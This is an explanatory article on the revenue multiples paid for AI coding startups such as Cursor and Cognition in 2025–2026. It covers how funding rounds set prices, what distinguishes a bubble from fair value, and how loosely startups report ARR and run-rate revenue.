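# AI Startup Valuations at High Revenue Multiples: Durable Value or Paper Wealth?

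## What is a revenue multiple, and how does a startup get a valuation?

A revenue multiple is a company's price divided by its yearly revenue. A company priced at $1 billion with yearly sales of $100 million has a revenue multiple of 10. Investors use revenue multiples mostly for young companies that have sales but no profits, and they are now the usual measure for startups that sell AI developer tools, meaning software that uses AI models to write, test, review or run code. Investors and acquirers have valued these startups at 15 to more than 50 times their annualised revenue. In the largest of these takeovers, the rocket company SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, for $60 billion, paid entirely in SpaceX shares.

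Multiples like these are far above those of ordinary companies. In the textbook chapter *Revenue Multiples and Sector-Specific Multiples*, Damodaran reports the multiples of 4,766 American firms in January 2011. Half of them had a market value below 1.3 times revenue, and three quarters were below 3.1. A small number traded at 100 times revenue or more, which pulled the average up to 36.

### How a funding round sets a price

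A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Someone with 1% of the shares owns 1% of the company and, if all shares carry the same rights, can expect 1% of whatever it pays out to its owners. Founders start with all the shares, give some to employees, and sell new ones to investors when the company needs money. Such a sale is called a funding round. In a venture round, the buyers are mainly venture capital funds, which pool other people's money to buy stakes in young private companies.

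No stock exchange quotes a price for a private company, so the company and its investors negotiate one. Typically a single fund, the lead investor, agrees with the company on the amount of money and the price per share, and other investors then join on those terms. The reasoning behind the price can be rough. Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2019), in *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, surveyed venture investors and found that 20% do not forecast a company's cash flows when they invest. The share was 31% among early-stage investors and 7% among late-stage investors. An early-stage fund will often start from the stake it wants. If a startup needs $10 million and the fund wants a fifth of the company, the valuation is $50 million, regardless of the company's prospects.

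That $50 million is a post-money valuation, which is the price per share in the latest round multiplied by all the company's shares, including the new ones. Subtracting the $10 million raised gives the pre-money valuation of $40 million.

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, raised over $2 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of $48 billion, according to the company's announcement, *Do it all with Devin* (2026). The trade site HedgeCo.Net, in *Cognition Raised Over $2 Billion at a $48 Billion Valuation* (2026), describes the $48 billion as post-money. Suppose, for round numbers, that Cognition had 460 million shares before the round and sold 20 million new ones at $100 each. The sale brings in $2 billion and leaves 480 million shares, which are worth $48 billion at $100 each. The new investors own 20 million of those shares, or about 4% of the company. An earlier owner's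 10% stake shrinks to about 9.6%, which is called dilution.

Investors paid about $2 billion for roughly 4% of the shares, and the $48 billion valuation applies their price per share to the other 96%. This is partly reasonable, since a buyer who pays $100 for one share presumably thinks another is worth about $100 too. But there may not be buyers for all 480 million shares at that price. The calculation also treats every share as identical, although the investors' shares usually carry protections that the others lack. *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) estimated that, for this reason, the reported valuations of 135 large American startups averaged 48% above fair value.

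Cognition's next round shows how much selling a small stake can change a company's valuation. On 3 December 2026, Cognition (2026) announced that it had raised over $3 billion at a valuation of $78 billion. If that figure is also post-money, the new investors bought a little under 4% of the company, and the value of the existing shares rose from $48 billion to about $75 billion in three months. By this measure, the owners of those shares became about $27 billion richer, though they may not have received any cash from the round.

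### Why buyers look at revenue

Investors usually compare an established company's price with its profit. This does not work for a startup that loses money, because a price divided by a loss is meaningless. Investors can use revenue instead, which is available for almost any company that sells something. Damodaran gives two more reasons why revenue multiples are popular. Accounting choices about items such as depreciation and research spending distort revenue less than profit, and revenue varies less from year to year.

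The multiple still depends on which revenue figure is used. Startups tend to quote run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue, often a single month's, scaled up to a year. A company that billed $75 million last month has a run rate of $900 million, even if its sales over the past twelve months were much lower. Cognition put its run rate at almost $900 million in September, so its price was about 53 times run-rate revenue. In December, its run rate was over $1.4 billion and its multiple was about 56. No auditor has to approve run-rate figures.

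Dividing the value of a company's shares by its revenue gives the price-to-sales ratio. Damodaran prefers to add the company's debts to the share value and subtract its cash before dividing, because revenue doesn't include the income that cash earns. The effect is easy to see after a large funding round. Subtracting only the new $2 billion from Cognition's September price lowers its multiple from 53 to about 51.

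The main danger of a revenue multiple is that it can make a company that sells a lot at a loss look valuable. Revenue is worth something to an owner only if part of it eventually becomes cash, which depends on how fast the company grows and how much each sale costs to deliver. Gross margin reflects that delivery cost, because it is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. For an AI developer tool, this direct cost includes payments for AI models and computing.

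Alder and Birch are two invented companies. Each has revenue of $100 million and a price of $2 billion, so each has a revenue multiple of 20, but they differ in growth and gross margin. In this example, salaries, marketing and other overheads take 35% of revenue at both companies, a buyer five years from now will pay 20 times yearly profit for either, and investors want a return of 15% a year for the risk. The example leaves out tax and any cash the companies earn or burn before the sale.

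| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue today | $100 million | $100 million |
| Price today | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Yearly growth for five years | 60% | 20% |
| Revenue in year five | $1,049 million | $249 million |
| Gross margin | 75% | 40% |
| Profit in year five | $419 million | $12 million |
| Value in year five | $8.4 billion | $249 million |
| Value today, discounted at 15% a year | $4.2 billion | $124 million |

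At 20 times revenue, Alder is priced at less than half of what it is worth and Birch at about 16 times what it is worth. Part of the gap comes from growth and the rest from margin. The margin has a larger effect than the two percentages suggest because, after overheads of 35% of revenue, Alder keeps 40 cents of each dollar and Birch keeps 5.

But Alder is cheap only if the forecast holds. If it grew 30% a year instead of 60%, it would be worth about $1.5 billion today, and a multiple of 20 would be too high. Alder would be worth its current price if it grew about 38% a year.

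Damodaran derives the same dependence algebraically. For a company that has settled into steady growth, the price-to-sales ratio is

price ÷ revenue = net margin × payout ratio × (1 + g) ÷ (k − g)

where the net margin is profit as a share of revenue, the payout ratio is the share of profit that goes to the owners, g is the yearly growth rate and k is the return that investors require. A mature company with a 25% margin, an 80% payout, growth of 3% and a required return of 10% comes out at about 2.9 times revenue. Nobody can reach 50 with plausible numbers for a mature company. A price of 50 times revenue is almost entirely a price for growth that has not happened yet.

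Growth also depends on margin, because profits pay for expansion. In one of Damodaran's worked examples, the formula gives a multiple of 2.35 for a company with a 10% margin and five years of 20% growth. Halving the margin to 5% also halves growth, since the company has less to reinvest, and the multiple falls by two thirds, to about 0.77. Startups can avoid this constraint for a while by using money from funding rounds, instead of profits, to grow.

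### Round prices, takeover prices and market prices

Reports of what a startup is "worth" mix prices that come about in quite different ways.

In a funding round, the company and a lead investor agree on a share price. Investors buy a few percent of the shares, most of them usually new, and the company receives the cash from the new ones. Someone who thinks the price is far too high can decline to invest but has no practical way to push it down. On a stock exchange, they could sell the shares short, which means borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reviews research showing that optimists can set the price when pessimists cannot act on their view, which is largely the case in private rounds.

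In an acquisition, the buyer purchases all or nearly all of a company's shares at a price the two boards negotiate, usually subject to a shareholder vote. That price is a stronger test of the company's value than a funding round, because the buyer has to pay for the other 96% as well. The buyer also gets control, and may pay extra for it. The test is weaker when the buyer pays in shares, because a $60 billion price then depends on what the buyer's own shares are worth.

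Once a company has listed on an exchange, the people trading its shares each day set the price. Only a small fraction of the shares changes hands in a normal session, but the company's market value is the latest price multiplied by the total number of shares, as in a funding round. Unlike in a funding round, trading is continuous and open to sceptics, and the company must publish audited accounts. A holder of a modest stake can also sell it for cash within minutes, although a founder with a fifth of the company couldn't do so without moving the price.

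### What it would mean for a price to be wrong

Economists judge a price against discounted cash flow, the sum of all the cash an owner can expect, with later and riskier cash counting for less. Wang and Chen divide each year's cash flow by (1 + r)^t, where t is the number of the year and r is the required return, then add up the results and a discounted final value for the years after the forecast. At a required return of 15% a year, $100 received in five years is worth about $50 today.

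Because expected cash is an average over possible futures, a single company's outcome is weak evidence of whether its price was fair. Suppose a startup has a one-in-five chance of being worth $250 billion in today's money and will otherwise be worth nothing. Its fair price is $50 billion. An investor who buys in at $48 billion has made a sound purchase but will lose everything four times out of five. If the chance is really one in ten, the fair price is $25 billion, and the same investor has paid nearly double. One time in ten, that investor will still make five times the money and appear to have judged the price well.

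A price can also exceed fundamental value because owners believe they can resell at an even higher one. Brunnermeier (2008), in *Bubbles*, defines this as a bubble, but economists do not all use the word this way. The survey *What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (2025) finds that the most common definition is a departure from the present value of expected cash flows, while others depend on how the price itself behaves. Combining the most common definition with Brunnermeier's reason for the departure gives the useful meaning of a bubble as a price above what expected cash flows can support, sustained by the hope of resale.

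A startup's price contains a bubble when no buyer, now or later, could justify it by the company's profits. Hope of resale alone doesn't make a bubble, because every venture fund plans to sell its shares eventually, and that is sound if the last buyer wants the company for its profits. Wang and Chen split the price into a fundamental part and a bubble part. In the simplest case, the bubble part has to grow at the investors' required return, because it pays out no cash and growth is the only reward for holding it. If $20 billion of a startup's valuation were bubble and investors wanted 15% a year, that part would have to reach about $40 billion in five years, with each new buyer putting in more money than the last.

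Paper wealth is the value of shares at a quoted or negotiated price, before they are turned into cash. Durable value is value that is later realized through cash flows or sales for cash. Nearly all startup wealth begins on paper, including the part that proves durable. Durability can also differ between owners, since a founder who sells for cash at the top of a bubble keeps that money even after the buyer's shares lose value.

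Telling a fair price from a bubble takes several kinds of evidence, and a change in the multiple is of limited help. Cognition's valuation rose from $26 billion in May 2026 to $48 billion in September. In *Cognition hit $48bn without paying a higher multiple*, Dina (2026) pointed out that run-rate revenue had risen nearly as fast, from $492 million to almost $900 million, so the multiple was about 53 both times. Dina took this as evidence against a bubble, because bubble arguments usually depend on investors paying more for each dollar of revenue. The steady multiple does show that the price followed reported revenue, but not that 53 was right in May. The same multiple is also a more demanding bet at a higher valuation, since the September investors need Cognition to become nearly twice as large as the May investors did for the same return.

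The companies' own economics are better evidence. If customers stay and each sale leaves a profit after the cost of the AI models, there is at least a case that future cash flow justifies the price. If the price makes sense only with a market share or margin that no comparable company has reached, it is more likely that investors are paying it because they expect to resell. Cash sales of the company or its shares are also evidence, particularly large sales to buyers who can inspect the books and don't plan to resell.

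Looking at many companies at once helps separate judgement from luck. When prices are fair, the few winners should roughly pay for the many failures. This check is weaker when all the companies depend on the same technology. Wang and Chen describe a model by Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi in which investors gradually learn how productive a new technology is. As the technology spreads, uncertainty about individual firms turns into uncertainty about the whole economy, and share prices can soar and then fall together even if investors acted sensibly. Such a crash would look just like a burst bubble, so it is better to ask what investors could reasonably have expected when they bought. The answer depends on a model of future cash flows and of the return investors should demand, so an analyst who finds a price too high may have the wrong model.

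## What prices have AI coding companies fetched, compared with their revenue?

Since the start of 2025, most AI coding companies with a published price and revenue figure have sold shares at valuations of 15 to 56 times revenue. The revenue is either run-rate revenue or annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is the yearly value of the subscriptions now in force. Companies and reporters don't clearly distinguish between the two. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, says Cursor and its press coverage have used "annualised revenue" and ARR somewhat interchangeably. Cognition described its May 2026 figure of $492 million as run-rate revenue, but SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Cognition more than doubles valuation in new $1B+ round* (2026) called it annualised recurring revenue.

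The table lists the prices company by company. It includes reported talks, which are weaker evidence because nobody has yet paid the price.

| Date | Company | Price | Reported revenue | Kind of revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2025 | Cursor | $2.5 billion | over $50 million (implied) | ARR | under 50 |
| Early 2025 (talks) | Cursor | $10 billion | over $150 million | ARR | up to 67 |
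| June 2025 | Cursor | $9.9 billion | over $500 million | ARR | about 20 |
| November 2025 | Cursor | $29.3 billion | over $1 billion | Run-rate | about 29 |
| April 2026 (talks) | Cursor | $50 billion | $2 billion | Run-rate | 25 |
| April 2026 (option to buy) | Cursor | $60 billion | $2 billion | Run-rate | 30 |
| June 2026 (takeover) | Cursor | $60 billion | $4 billion | Run-rate | 15 |
| September 2025 | Cognition | $10.2 billion | $73 million (in June) | ARR | 140 |
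| May 2026 | Cognition | $26 billion | $492 million | Run-rate | 53 |
| September 2026 | Cognition | $48 billion | almost $900 million | Run-rate | 53 |
| October 2026 (talks) | Cognition | $70–80 billion | | | |
| December 2026 | Cognition | $78 billion | over $1.4 billion | Run-rate | 56 |
| September 2025 | Replit | $3 billion | $150 million | Run-rate | 20 |
| December 2025 | Lovable | $6.6 billion | $200 million (in November) | ARR | 33 |
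| 2026 | Lovable | $13.3 billion | | | |
| April 2026 | Factory | $1.5 billion | | | |
| September 2026 | Factory | $5 billion | | | |
| August 2026 | CodeRabbit | $1.5 billion | | | |
| August 2026 | Blacksmith | $550 million | | | |
| October 2026 | Blacksmith | $1 billion | "tens of millions" | ARR | about 10 to 50 |

### Cursor

Cursor's valuation rose 24-fold in about a year and a half. According to the private-company research firm Sacra, Cursor raised $105 million at a $2.5 billion valuation in its Series B funding round. About three months later, it was talking to investors about a $10 billion valuation. Mascarenhas and Palazzolo reported in *The Math Behind a $10 Billion Valuation For Cursor* that the company's annual recurring revenue (ARR) had tripled to more than $150 million in four months. ARR was therefore about $50 million at the start of that period and probably somewhat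 higher when the Series B investors agreed on a price, so they valued Cursor at a little under 50 times ARR. The $10 billion valuation would have been up to 67 times ARR.

Mascarenhas and Palazzolo explained the $10 billion valuation by noting that other prominent AI startups had recently sold at similar multiples. Investors often reason this way, and it helps them avoid paying more than their competitors would. But comparing these startups with each other can't show whether all of them are overpriced.

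Cursor closed its next round in June 2025 at a valuation of $9.9 billion and announced that its ARR had passed $500 million. The valuation was roughly unchanged, but it had fallen from 67 times revenue to 20 within a few months. In November, Cursor (2025) raised another $2.3 billion at a post-money valuation of $29.3 billion. Its annualised revenue had recently topped $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, Google back $2.3B round for AI code editor startup Cursor* (2025). Revenue had doubled since June while the valuation had tripled, so investors were paying about 45% more for each dollar of revenue.

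On 21 April 2026, SpaceX announced that it would either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work. In *SpaceX x Cursor*, an analyst's note for the data company PitchBook, Granda (2026) put Cursor's run-rate revenue at $2 billion. Cursor had reportedly been raising money at a $50 billion valuation, or 25 times revenue, and SpaceX's purchase price was 30 times revenue. Granda called that multiple "rich but not irrational" for a developer tool with real momentum among large companies.

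The two companies signed the merger agreement on 16 June at the same $60 billion. By this time Cursor had annualised revenue of $4 billion, according to Lazarus (2026), in *SpaceX’ surging stock paid for the $60 billion Cursor acquisition*. The multiple had halved:

April: $60 billion ÷ $2 billion = 30

June: $60 billion ÷ $4 billion = 15

Both multiples are correct for their dates. SpaceX agreed to the $60 billion price when it knew of about $2 billion in revenue, so 30 is closer to what it was willing to pay per dollar of revenue. The June multiple of 15 is lower because revenue grew after the price was fixed, whether through good luck or good judgement. If Cursor had stalled, SpaceX could have paid $10 billion to walk away, and there would have been no June multiple.

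Cursor's revenue may not have doubled in eight weeks. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* puts annualised revenue at $1.2 billion at the end of 2025, rising to $4 billion. If it grew at a steady percentage rate between the new year and mid-June, it would have reached about $2.7 billion by 21 April. The $2 billion in Granda's note would then have been somewhat out of date, and SpaceX's price would have been about 22 times revenue when it was set.

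Some reports of the takeover give a third figure for Cursor's revenue. Catenaa (2026), a small news site, puts annualised revenue at roughly $2.6 billion by mid-2026, which would make the price 23 times revenue. At least one report describes the $2.6 billion as revenue from business customers only. If so, businesses supplied about 65% of the $4 billion total and individual programmers the remaining $1.4 billion. That is plausible because Lazarus reports that Cursor's business segment tripled in the first quarter of 2026. But $2.6 billion is also close to the steady-growth estimate for April, so it could be an older total that reporters kept repeating. The price was 15 times revenue in June if the total was $4 billion, and at most 23 times on any figure published for that month.

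Cursor forecast run-rate revenue of more than $6 billion by the end of 2026, according to Sacra, which would make SpaceX's purchase price less than 10 times revenue. The takeover closed in August, as reported in The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*, so Cursor no longer has its own share price to compare with the forecast.

### Cognition

Cognition's price is easier to follow because the company published its revenue with each round in 2026. The multiple stayed at about 53 from May to September, so nearly all of the rise in price came from revenue:

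May: $492 million × 52.8 = $26 billion

September: $900 million × 53.3 = $48 billion

Over those 15 weeks, Cognition's price rose 85%, its revenue rose 83% and its multiple rose 1%. The 1% rise may not be real, because Cognition gave its September revenue only as "almost" $900 million. People who already held shares in May gained about 77% rather than 85%, because about $2 billion of the $48 billion price was cash from the new investors.

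The multiple had not always been steady. In September 2025 Cognition sold shares at a $10.2 billion valuation, according to The Next Web's *Cognition just raised $1 billion at a $26 billion valuation*. Its latest disclosed revenue figure at the time was ARR of $73 million for June, which gives a multiple of 140. *AI coding startup Cognition raises $2B at $48B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that Cognition bought the AI code editor Windsurf in July, so the June figure leaves out Windsurf's customers and the multiple is too high. Still, revenue grew much faster than the valuation between that round and the next one.

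Cognition's growth has since slowed but is still very fast. Its run rate was $37 million in May 2025 and grew about 13-fold over the following year, partly because it bought Windsurf. From May to September 2026, the run rate grew at an annual pace of about eightfold. From September to December, when it passed $1.4 billion, the pace was between sixfold and sevenfold. Cognition's multiple still edged up to 56, although slower growth should ordinarily lower a company's multiple. Its December investors therefore expected the growth to last longer than the May investors had, expected better profits from it, or accepted a lower return.

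Reports of talks can make multiples look higher than they are when the latest published revenue is out of date. *Cognition weighs funding at up to $80bn valuation, Business Insider reports* (Dina, 2026) summarises a Business Insider report that Cognition had offers at $70 billion to $80 billion in October. Those prices were 78 to 89 times the latest published revenue, which was $900 million in September. If Cognition grew steadily between September and December, its run rate in late October was about $1.16 billion, and the offers were 60 to 69 times revenue.

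### Lovable, Replit, Factory, CodeRabbit and Blacksmith

Lovable and Replit sell tools that let people build software by describing what they want, and many of their users are not programmers. In September 2025, Replit announced a valuation of $3 billion, 20 times its annualised revenue of $150 million. Lovable raised money that December at a valuation of $6.6 billion, about 33 times the $200 million of annual recurring revenue it had announced a month earlier. It has since raised $400 million at $13.3 billion, double its December valuation, according to Law360's *AI Coding Startup Lovable Raises $400M At $13.3B Valuation*.

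The valuation of Factory, which sells coding agents to large companies, more than tripled from $1.5 billion in April 2026 to $5 billion in September, according to Dina (2026), in *Factory raises $200M at a $5B valuation for its AI coding agents*. Without a revenue figure, its multiple is unknown, but a $5 billion valuation would imply revenue of about $333 million at Cursor's June multiple of 15, or about $94 million at Cognition's multiple of 53.

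CodeRabbit, whose software checks code changes for bugs and security flaws, has more than 17,000 customers and raised $143 million at $1.5 billion post-money in August 2026 (Dina, 2026, *CodeRabbit raised $143m to read the code AI wrote*). The customer count allows a rough check on its revenue multiple. At 53 times revenue, the average customer would be paying about $1,700 a year, and at 15 times, about $5,900. Both are believable bills for a business with a few dozen programmers, so CodeRabbit could be at the top or bottom of the range.

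Blacksmith runs the automated tests that code has to pass before release. Its valuation rose from $550 million to $1 billion in about two months (Nolan, 2026, *AI code-testing startup Blacksmith hits $1 billion valuation as AI-written code surges*). Its chief executive said that annual recurring revenue (ARR) had grown 17-fold since the start of the year and was in the tens of millions. If that means between $20 million and $100 million, investors paid 10 to 50 times ARR. Over the same two months, its customer count rose from about 5,000 to more than 10,000. Its valuation per customer was about $110,000 in August and no more than $100,000 in October, so the valuation rose with the size of the business.

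### Listed software companies and the role of growth

Listed software companies are much cheaper relative to their revenue. Jamin Ball, an investor at Altimeter, tracks listed cloud-software companies in his newsletter, Clouded Judgement. For most of 2025, their median valuation was roughly five to six times the revenue analysts expected over the next twelve months. Share prices have moved since then, so this is only a rough yardstick. Compared with a multiple of six, SpaceX paid two and a half times as much for each dollar of Cursor's revenue in June, and investors in Cognition paid about nine times as much in December.

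Public companies sometimes trade at far more than 6 times revenue. SpaceX's market value was $2.51 trillion the day before it signed the Cursor agreement, according to Lazarus, which is about 157 times the 2025 revenue of $16 billion that Granda gives. SpaceX's main businesses, however, are rockets and satellite internet.

Revenue multiples for AI startups are hard to compare with those for other startups, because private companies disclose their valuations more readily than their sales. PitchBook and Carta, a company that keeps ownership records for startups, both publish data on funding rounds, but typical prices alone don't show which group has the higher multiple. An AI company that fetched twice the price of another startup at the same stage would have a lower multiple if it had three times the revenue.

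Growth is the obvious explanation for the gap with listed software. In *Cursor Went From 1M to 1B Revenue in Two Years*, written for Carta, Walker (2025) attributes Cursor's price of nearly $30 billion mainly to growth and says no earlier startup had gone from $1 million to $1 billion in revenue so fast. A company growing like this looks more expensive as a multiple of today's revenue than of next year's. Investors who bought into Cognition at $26 billion in May 2026 paid 53 times its revenue at the time, but that price was 29 times September's revenue and less than 19 times December's.

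By a similar calculation, Cognition's December price of $78 billion would equal 6 times revenue once revenue reached $13 billion, about nine times the present level. That would take around 14 months at the growth rate from September to December, or a little over three years if revenue only doubled each year. The investors would have earned nothing by then, because this assumes the price stays at $78 billion. For them to earn 15% a year, the price would have to rise too, and the multiple would take about four years to fall to 6 if revenue doubled each year.

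So growth can account for nearly all of the gap if the recent pace lasts for another year or so, but for much less if growth soon falls to the rate of an ordinary software company. Growth is less useful for explaining why one AI coding company costs more than another. Cursor's revenue more than tripled in the first half of 2026, by Sacra's figures, while Cognition's nearly tripled between May and December. Yet Cursor sold for 15 times revenue in June and Cognition for 53 to 56 times. This is partly because Cursor's price had been fixed since April. Buyers also doubted Cursor's future because Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to sell competing coding tools, and revenue growth doesn't capture those doubts.

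### Failures and unannounced rounds

For every company with two completed funding rounds in the table, the second valuation is higher. That is partly because companies choose what to announce. A startup that doubles its valuation issues a press release, usually with its best revenue figure. One that raises money at the same or a lower valuation has good reason not to publicize it, and one that can't raise money has no round to announce.

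The effect on an average can be large. Suppose 20 startups each raise money at 20 times revenue. A year later, the eight that have done well announce new rounds at 40 times revenue. The other 12 raise nothing, and a buyer would pay only 5 times revenue for them. The average across all 20 has slipped to 19, but anyone who follows only the announcements will conclude that multiples have doubled.

Some companies failed or sold under pressure during this period. Investors once valued Builder.ai, a London company that sold AI-assisted app development, at more than $1 billion, but it went into insolvency in May 2025. OpenAI's bid for Windsurf collapsed, Google then hired Windsurf's founders, and Cognition bought what remained in July 2025. Three weeks after announcing the purchase, Cognition laid off 30 people and offered the remaining 200 or so employees nine months' salary to leave, according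 to Riley.

Takeovers also end a company's price record before a lower price can appear. Cursor bought the startups Graphite in December 2025 and Firetiger in August 2026. Private buyers seldom have to publish what they pay for small companies, so outsiders can have trouble telling a disappointing sale from a successful one. Cursor itself might have struggled more without SpaceX. Lazarus recalls that three months before the June agreement, people in Silicon Valley were already predicting Cursor's demise because it seemed to be losing ground to Anthropic and OpenAI.

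## How reliable are the revenue figures?

Most of the multiples above divide a price by a revenue figure that the company calculated and announced itself. Companies use four measures of revenue, and accounting standards define only one of them, so the same sales can produce very different totals.

Accounting standards define recognised revenue, which a company books as it delivers the service. A customer who pays $120,000 in advance for a year adds $10,000 to recognised revenue each month. The usual figure covers a completed quarter or year, so it understates a fast-growing company's current rate of revenue.

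In *How AI Startups Hallucinate Their Revenue Metrics*, the newsletter writer lesbarclays recommends calculating annual recurring revenue (ARR) by taking last year's subscription revenue, adding new and expanded subscriptions, and subtracting cancelled ones. A quicker method is to multiply the latest month's subscription revenue by 12. A strict version includes only fixed-price contracts that last at least a year and can't be ended early, and it excludes usage-based charges, but many companies are less strict. Committed ARR, also known as contracted ARR, adds signed contracts that have not yet started or been billed.

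Run-rate revenue scales all recent revenue, including usage charges, up to a full year. If a company with identical sales every day multiplied one month's revenue by 12, its run rate would be 11% higher in March than in February, because March has three more days. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, avoids this problem for its usage sales. According to a Reuters Breakingviews report quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), it multiplies the last 28 days of usage sales by 13, then adds 12 times its monthly subscription revenue.

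### One company, six revenue figures

Cedar is an invented company that sells an AI coding tool. Its monthly revenue rose steadily from $1 million in January to $2.8 million in November, then jumped to $4 million in December. Customers on yearly contracts paid $1.5 million of the December total. Customers on a monthly plan, who can cancel before each renewal, paid another $0.5 million. The remaining $2 million came from usage charges, which were about double their usual level because one customer was rewriting its old software.

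Cedar has also signed a contract worth $12 million a year that starts in April. A bank is trying the tool in a free pilot, and Cedar hopes the bank will later pay $4 million a year. Investors have just valued Cedar at $1 billion.

| Measure | Calculation | Revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARR, yearly contracts only | $1.5 million × 12 | $18 million | 56 |
| ARR, with the monthly plan | $2 million × 12 | $24 million | 42 |
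| Recognised revenue | past 12 months added up | $25 million | 40 |
| Committed ARR | $24 million + $12 million | $36 million | 28 |
| Run-rate revenue | $4 million × 12 | $48 million | 21 |
| Run rate plus the signed contract and the pilot | $48 million + $12 million + $4 million | $64 million | 16 |

Cedar could defend any of the first five figures if it said which measure it was using. It could not defend the last one, because the bank pays nothing and has promised nothing. The run rate is the most easily distorted of the five, since one customer's extra $1 million of usage in December adds $12 million to it. But recognised revenue is also misleading, because it includes months when Cedar was a quarter of its present size.

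### The dispute over inflated ARR

On 17 April 2026 Scott Stevenson, the founder of the legal AI company Spellbook, called contracted ARR "a huge scam in AI startups". According to lesbarclays, he objected that companies report the later, larger payments in a contract as recurring revenue today. If a customer signs up to pay $100,000 this year, rising to $300,000 in the third year, a startup may count $300,000 from the first day, even though some of these contracts let the customer leave before the third year. The startup may then announce its total contracted ARR simply as ARR.

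Nikunj Kothari, an investor at FPV Ventures, had made similar complaints in December 2025 about practices such as counting free trials as if every user would pay, counting pilots before the customer had bought anything, and treating spoken promises as signed contracts. Fortune's *Founders are using creative accounting to boost lofty ‘ARR’* (2025) had reported on the problem in September.

At least one founder has admitted to inflating his figure. Cluely, which makes an AI assistant, announced ARR of $7 million in the summer of 2025. In March 2026 its founder said the true figure had been about $5.2 million, according to the business site Development Corporate. The announced figure was about 35% too high. Even Cluely's run rate, a more generous measure, was only $6.3 million.

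One admission and complaints from investors and founders don't show how common the practice is. State of AI's *The Problem With ARR* (2026), published by a marketing firm, points out that growth benchmarks have the same weakness. In surveys by the investment firm ICONIQ, the growth rate needed to rank in the top quarter of companies with $1 million to $10 million of ARR rose from 485% a year to 515%. Nobody knows how much of that rise came from looser counting rather than faster growth.

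The main defence is that professional investors see the real figures before they buy. They can read the contracts and ask what each group of customers has paid month by month. State of AI reports that most investors quoted in the trade press understand ARR's weaknesses, and that more of them now ask for this detail. Itay Inbar of Greenfield Partners says founders who can't explain their growth quickly lose credibility.

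If that is right, inflated announcements mostly mislead everyone else. Suppose Cedar's investors read its contracts and knowingly paid 56 times its strict ARR. If Cedar then announced "ARR of $64 million", outsiders would calculate a multiple of only 16 for the same price. Those outsiders include employees, many of whom accept shares in place of some salary. In an example from lesbarclays, a new employee hears that a company has $100 million of ARR, but only $10 million of it is contracted subscriptions. Another $25 million is usage revenue, and $65 million is low-margin revenue that the company mostly passes on to others.

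Even seeing the real figures may not make investors cautious. State of AI argues that if a fund loses money on doubtful ARR, many others will have made the same mistake, but a fund that misses the leading startup will be criticized for a decade. That would give investors a reason to accept figures they don't fully believe.

Startups also argue that usage-based pricing leaves them with no better yearly measure. Their customers haven't committed to a full year, so any yearly figure has to be an extrapolation. This is a good defence of run-rate revenue, and lesbarclays, despite the criticism, prefers run-rate or recognised revenue to ARR for companies that sell mainly AI products. But the argument doesn't justify calling the result ARR or including customers who pay nothing.

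### Usage charges and experimental spending

A subscriber pays the same amount every month until it cancels, however much it uses the software. Usage revenue depends on how much the customer uses it. When a customer finishes a large project, its bill can halve the next month even though it hasn't cancelled anything.

Kothari gives the example of a coding platform with 1,000 customers who each pay $20 a month for a subscription and together spend another $200,000 a month on usage. The company makes $240,000 a year from subscriptions and $2.4 million from usage, and it reports "$2.6M ARR". If usage fell by 40%, total revenue would fall by 36%, even if no subscribers left.

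Some of this usage comes from customers who are still testing whether a product is useful to them. Araki calls the revenue from such usage "experimental run-rate revenue" in *Your AI Revenue is Not Recurrent*, written for the investment firm Intel Capital. A typical customer might use a product lightly for two months, heavily for two more while processing its own data, and then not at all because managers have dropped the project.

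New customers can hide this pattern. Suppose ten companies start an experiment each month, and each spends $25,000 a month for four months and then leaves. From the fourth month on, 40 companies are always paying, and revenue is a steady $1 million a month, a run rate of $12 million a year. But if new customers stopped arriving, the startup would collect only $1.5 million more before its revenue reached zero.

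Araki would value experimental revenue separately from revenue from customers who use the product in their everyday business. In his example, a startup earns $1.4 million a month, or $16.8 million a year, and an investor who applies a multiple of 15 to all of it values the company at $252 million. If only $0.4 million a month comes from everyday business use, that part is worth $72 million at the same multiple. The experimental $1 million a month is worth $60 million at a multiple of 5, which brings the total to $132 million. Araki chose both multiples for illustration, so the example doesn't establish how large the discount on experimental revenue should be.

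The prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, before listing its shares, suggests that customers commit to little usage revenue in advance. About 80% of its sales in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Many of these businesses can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it had earned in the previous three months.

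Relying on a few large customers can make such revenue even less steady. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of the year's revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies. It would lose that revenue if it fully enforced those policies.

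### Sales through cloud partners

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When a customer pays one of these partners $100 for Claude, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the partner's share as an expense, which is called gross booking. Under net booking, it would record only the amount it keeps as revenue. OpenAI books some of its partner sales net, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026).

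Accounting rules allow either method, depending on the company's role in the sale. A company that controls the service and is responsible for delivering it is the principal and books the full sale, or gross. One that only arranges a sale for someone else is an agent and books just its fee. Collins (2026) notes in *Anthropic, First Read* that Anthropic regards itself as the principal and uses gross booking in its prospectus.

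Estimates of how much net booking would lower Anthropic's reported revenue differ widely. In April 2026, Fortune's *OpenAI revenue chief accuses rival Anthropic of goosing revenue projections* (2026) described an internal memo in which OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, claimed that Anthropic overstated its revenue by about $8 billion a year. That is roughly a quarter of the run rate of more than $30 billion that Anthropic had just announced. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net booking would lower the figure by only 6% to 10%.

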